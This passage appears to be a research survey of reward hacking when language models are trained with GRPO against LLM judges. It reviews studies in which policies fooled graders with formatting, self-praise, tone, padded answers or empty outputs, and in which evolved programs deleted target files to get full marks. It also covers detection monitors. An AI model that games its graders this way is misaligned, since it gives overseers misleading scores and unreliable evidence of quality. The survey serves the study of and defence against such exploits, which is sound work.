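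Ties cannot be the full explanation, because another of their experiments greatly increased them without harming the policy. When GPT-OSS-20B gave only true-or-false verdicts on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's medical answers, 69% of pairs were tied, compared with 35% when it wrote an explanation first. The share of uniform groups rose from 6% to 39%. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 0.262 on one medical test and 0.323 on the other, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 for the policy trained with the judge that explained first. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run, so the difference may have narrowed later.

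Counting ties would also be a poor way to choose a temperature. Sampling true-or-false verdicts at a higher temperature would probably break many ties, because the judge would sometimes reach different verdicts on equally good responses. Those differences would be noise, and GRPO would train on them as if they were real. Ratings are more useful if they break ties by giving a higher score to the response that meets a criterion more fully.

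### Better judgments and better policies

More accurate judgments did not reliably lead to better policies. Zhang and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on stored responses with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Switching GPT-OSS-20B from true-or-false verdicts to ratings made it less accurate in all four combinations of policy and subject, but the policies trained with its ratings usually did better.

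The accuracy measures may explain part of this mismatch. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating of 7 gets 90% credit if the stronger models averaged 8, so the two accuracy figures measure somewhat different things. Both also weight every verdict equally, whereas GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same question. A judge that rates every response a point too low is inaccurate but can still rank the responses perfectly.

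The repeatability measure also gives partial credit for ratings that are close to each other. By this measure, ratings were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. Partial credit makes sense here because moving from 7 to 8 changes a criterion's contribution to the reward by a tenth as much as moving from false to true. Finer scores can therefore make the reward less sensitive to sampling without changing the temperature.

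In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with the models at temperature 1. Overall, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied between tasks. This is a reason for caution about the 0–10 scale, but it may do less harm in training than these results suggest. The agreement statistic penalises a judge for being generally too generous or too strict, and that bias would mostly cancel within a GRPO group.

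The position of the explanation had a more consistent effect than the type of verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was greatest with the weaker judge, perhaps because a mistaken explanation given first can lead it to the wrong verdict. Putting the verdict first also makes the effect of temperature easier to predict, because the sharpening calculation for a one-token verdict applies directly.

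Scoring all criteria in one reply, as the Los Alamos judge did, used fewer calls than scoring each criterion separately, but did better in only six of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge became more lenient when it scored the criteria together, especially on those early and in the middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the final scores in these experiments. It belongs to the same family as the stronger training judge and used the same kind of rubric, so the two models may share biases. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which format raises GPT-OSS-120B's scores than of which format prevents exploitation.

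None of these studies trained two policies that differed only in the judge's temperature. The closest evidence suggests that such a comparison would find a modest difference in how fast the policy learns and little difference in the biases it could exploit. A fair comparison would also need a run that averages several verdicts at temperature 1. Both that run and a run at 0.1 would have less noise than single verdicts at temperature 1, so if the averaged run did better, the benefit could come from keeping the judge's uncertainty in the reward.

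## What was observed when models were trained against judges

None of the experiments so far trained two policies against the same judge while varying only one of the three safeguards between them. The remaining evidence comes from training runs in which developers chose their settings once and observed the result. How informative such a run is depends largely on whether anything other than the training judge measured the policy's answers.

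### The Los Alamos run

Bhattarai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. They trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70% of the questions. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged the answers with access to the rubric and source passage, while Llama was given only the question.

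On held-out questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the available rubric points. A copy trained by supervised learning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the policy trained with GRPO earned 71.7%. The GRPO run started from the original model, not the supervised copy. GPT-OSS-20B scored all three models, but only the GRPO policy had been trained against it.

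Bhattarai and colleagues report one run, which used all three safeguards, with the judge at a temperature of 0.1. They call these settings "part of the method rather than incidental implementation details", but they never switched any of them off, so the run cannot show what any of them contributed.

The clip probably had very little effect. A normalised rubric score can exceed 1 only if the judge breaks its instructions, and even then it seldom will. The final policy earned about 7.2 points on average on a ten-point rubric, so the judge would have had to add more than 2.8 points beyond what the rubric allowed for the clip to affect an average answer. For the original model's average answer, it would have had to add more than 7.4. The paper's pseudocode omits the clip.

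The zero for invalid replies could have mattered more. Suppose 31 responses in a group of 32 average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge's reply to the last one does not parse. With the formula used in this run, that response gets an advantage of about −4.5, however good it was. Bhattarai and colleagues counted zeros from invalid replies together with zeros that answers earned, so we can't tell from their count how often this happened.

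The paper asks whether the policy learned to answer well or to game the judge. Its main check was the reward on held-out questions, which rose along with the training reward. This is evidence against memorised answers, but a trick that works on any question would raise both rewards. The paper acknowledges this and says it has no human ratings or scores from an unrelated judge.

Better evidence comes from four benchmarks with fixed answers, where there is no judge to fool.

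| Benchmark | Original model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder subset of Main) | 24.24% | 32.32% |

The gain on GPQA Main is about 39 more correct answers out of 448, which is unlikely to be luck. However, the original model did no better than guessing among the four options, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning before choosing, or from giving the choice in a form that the scoring script recognises. Bhattarai and colleagues did not test the supervised copy on these benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the judge's rewards were needed for the gain.

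The policy gained 1 to 9 points on outside tests, so it seems to have improved in some respects. But its rubric reward rose by 46 points, and a good part of that rise could be specific to the judge, GPT-OSS-20B. The same judge scored the 8-billion-parameter policy close to GPT-OSS-120B, the model that wrote the rubrics. The training may have been unusually effective, or the policy may have learned to produce answers that GPT-OSS-20B scores highly.

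### A formatting style that fooled GPT-4o

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run in which the judge's scores visibly diverged from the correctness of the answers. Su was training models to decline unanswerable questions without losing their other abilities, and tested four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in total. Nothing odd happened except in the run that trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require several facts.

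GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference and replied "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". "Correct" earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Su used only for testing.

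Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its significant words. The table gives the results at the end of training for a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions. Su does not explain why the exploiting policy's figure in the table is so far below the 95% in the training curves.

| Model | Accepted by GPT-4o | Contains the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
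| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

GPT-4o accepted 47 of the exploiting policy's 150 answers, but about 40 of these did not contain the reference answer. This word-matching test is crude because it misses paraphrases, but it showed no such gap for the other models. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and invented sections titled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

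Random variation in the judge was not the cause. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five times, it accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them each time, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Across both benchmarks, only 3% to 5% of answers got different grades on different runs, whereas GPT-4o had accepted about 27% of the SimpleQA answers that did not contain the reference answer. Averaging five verdicts or lowering the temperature would therefore have left most of those errors in place. These results describe the finished policy, and a less random judge might still have made the style easier or harder to discover during training.

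Su also asked GPT-4o to reformat existing answers without changing their content, then graded them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. Su concludes that structured formatting sways GPT-4o in general, and that the exploiting policy had little left to gain from it. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but the exploiting policy's SimpleQA score also rose, from 31.3% to 41.3%, when GPT-4o reformatted its answers. The reformatting models may also have added some correct facts. Su does not report repeating the word-matching test on the reformatted answers, which would have checked this.

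The run had equivalents of two of the three safeguards. Its reward could only be 0 or 1, so clipping would have changed nothing, and an unreadable verdict earned 0. The judge's temperature, however, was 0.5. Su later replaced the judge's long, example-filled prompt with a five-line prompt that asks for one word, and lowered the temperature to 0. Su has not seen reward exploitation since. Because Su made both changes together, their effects cannot be separated, and it is not certain that either was needed. Four of the 16 original runs trained only on maths and never used this judge, so the exploit occurred in one of 12 relevant runs. If that is the true rate, 20 further runs would have about an 18% chance of showing no exploits even if the changes had no effect. Su does not give the number of later runs, saying only that there were "many more".

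### Weak and strong graders

Su noticed the problem because the exploit made the scores implausible. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to measure exploitation that a developer might miss. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. One grader supplied the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training.

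The training grader was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of scientific criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% of both. At each checkpoint, 25 steps apart, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last one:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

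With the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The rate on medical questions with the weak grader also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A rising rate does not by itself prove growing exploitation. Suppose the grader wrongly credits criteria worth 40 points in every interval because its verdicts are inconsistent. If the policy also gains 60 new points by meeting criteria, the rate is 40%. If learning slows and it gains only 20, the rate is 67%, even though exploitation has not grown. An outside test makes the result more convincing. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell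 to 0.277, while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 by the end.

The strong grader may also be better than these rates suggest. In a separate comparison with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the individual members of the panel, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been right.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted something related but different. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, with a similar split among the three types. A policy can learn to produce all three kinds of near miss, and a grader that reliably makes these mistakes will keep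 making them at a low temperature.

Each criterion in this study is either met or not met, and the program divides the credited weight by the total weight. The reward therefore always lies between 0 and 1, so clipping could not have affected it. The table of training settings lists the policy's temperature and a KL penalty of 0.01, but no temperature for the grader and no rule for malformed replies.

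More accurate grading did not solve every problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Panel judges who saw the rubric preferred the policy trained on medical questions with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

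The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. None of the three safeguards addresses this, because the program computes the score as intended. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving some criteria out of the reward during training, which limits how much a policy can gain from any single criterion. But if nearly all the criteria reward extra content, the remaining ones will still reward it.

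The judge in the Los Alamos run, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with the panel on about 90% of criteria, a rate much closer to the strong grader's than to the weak one's, and it could check answers against the source passage. But the rubrics list required elements and expected keywords and have no negative weights, so a policy could have gained reward by packing more into each answer. Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare the answers without the rubric.

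Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also learned to mislead them.

### Biases that researchers planted

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second looked for a chosen feature. The reward was

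$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Because the program recorded the two parts separately, the researchers could see when the policy began to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

The researchers tested four features: certain words or phrases, a warm tone, praise for its own answer, and a fixed three-part format. Each feature was the target in two runs, one on instruction following and one on medical questions. Qwen3-4B was the policy, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers counted it as starting when the bonus made the two rewards diverge and the feature became common among high-scoring answers.

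| Task and planted bias | Exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, none | – | 33.3 |
| Instruction following, certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following, format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical, none | – | 47.4 |
| Medical, tone | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical, certain words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
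| Medical, self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the instruction-following benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one. Two of the medical policies that exploited the reward still finished slightly above their starting score, so a developer who compared only the first and last scores would have thought training had worked.

Self-praise took longest to emerge and did the most damage. Early in training, answers that praised themselves tended to be worse, so the rubric score worked against the bonus. The policy picked up the warm tone and the favoured words sooner, as these were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. This pattern rests on six runs but is plausible, and it implies that the flaws a policy finds first may be those that look most like ordinary good writing.

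Wang and colleagues describe no clip on the combined reward, which could reach 1.5, and they don't state the judges' temperature or a rule for replies that do not parse. Clipping the reward at 1 would have helped little early in training, when scores were generally low, because it would reduce the 0.5 bonus only for answers with rubric scores above 0.5. An answer that scored 0.4 would still earn 0.9 with the bonus.

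In a separate test, shrinking the bonus delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. On medical questions, exploitation of the favoured words began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. For the format bias on instruction following, reducing the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 moved the start from step 262 to step 316. This result fits the theory for GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation restores much of the size of a small difference in reward.

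The experiment depends on the first judge measuring quality fairly. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. That is close enough to trust the large divergences.

The researchers also built an agent that searched the training logs for signs of exploitation without seeing the separate rewards. It found all six cases, and its estimates of when they began were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from 16 training steps one at a time, missed three. Answers with a friendly closing line look harmless unless they are compared with answers from 100 steps earlier.

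### Full marks for missing output

Even an unbiased scoring program can be exploited if it gives credit when there is nothing to score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects such cases from evolutionary computation, where a program repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the ones with the best scores. GenProg, which repairs faulty software this way, was given a sorting program to fix. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order.

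In another experiment, GenProg's candidates scored higher the closer their output came to target files on disk. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring program gave full marks when it found none, so the other candidates got full marks too, although their code was still broken.

Both are fail-open defaults, and a zero for missing output or a missing reference would have removed the reward in each case. If the second case had used GRPO and every response in a group had scored 1, the policy would have stopped learning from rewards while the reward curve showed perfect performance. With a fail-closed default, it would also have stopped learning, but the curve would have dropped to zero and somebody would have investigated.

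*Checking the Checkers* describes ten runs that trained language models on maths problems against a judge that accepted or rejected each answer. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. Empty answers made up 88% of those the judge wrongly accepted. Giving them zero reward before calling the judge would have been easy and would have prevented most of these errors.

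The experimenters retrained the judges to reject the tricks they had found, which prevented the collapses. This may not have been enough, because when they searched again, they found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### One run or ten

The ten maths runs differed only in their random seed, and half of them went wrong. Someone who had trained only one policy would have had an even chance of concluding that the judge was safe. The main weakness of the Los Alamos run as evidence for its safeguards is that it was a single run. Even if an independent judge had found no exploitation, a setup that fails half the time could have produced the same result.

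Su's case shows that a policy can learn to sway GPT-4o through formatting, because the word matching and repeated grading rule out the obvious alternative explanations. But a single run does not establish how often this happens, or why Qwen3-8B showed no sign of it with the same judge and questions. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy per setting, but the weak grader led to rising exploitation rates in both subjects and at all three model sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

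Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, as did Su, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in the runs described here. Results that recur across these studies could therefore reflect a weakness or strength shared by Qwen models.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports 42 training runs, with two to four seeds per setting, in which judges graded small policies' solutions to problems without seeing a reference answer. As training went on, the judges accepted more of the answers, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

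*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether a developer could predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. For each flaw, the researchers measured how often the judge accepted it and how often the untrained policy produced it. Using both rates, they identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs where one occurred, compared with six using the judge's acceptance rate alone. The flaw a judge accepts most often may not be the one exploited, because a policy that never produces the pattern cannot learn from it.

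All these exploits arose on hard prompts, where GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. So even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can teach a policy to exploit those mistakes if honest answers to the same prompt usually fail. Masking the pattern with the highest predicted risk delayed exploitation and shifted it to a different pattern.
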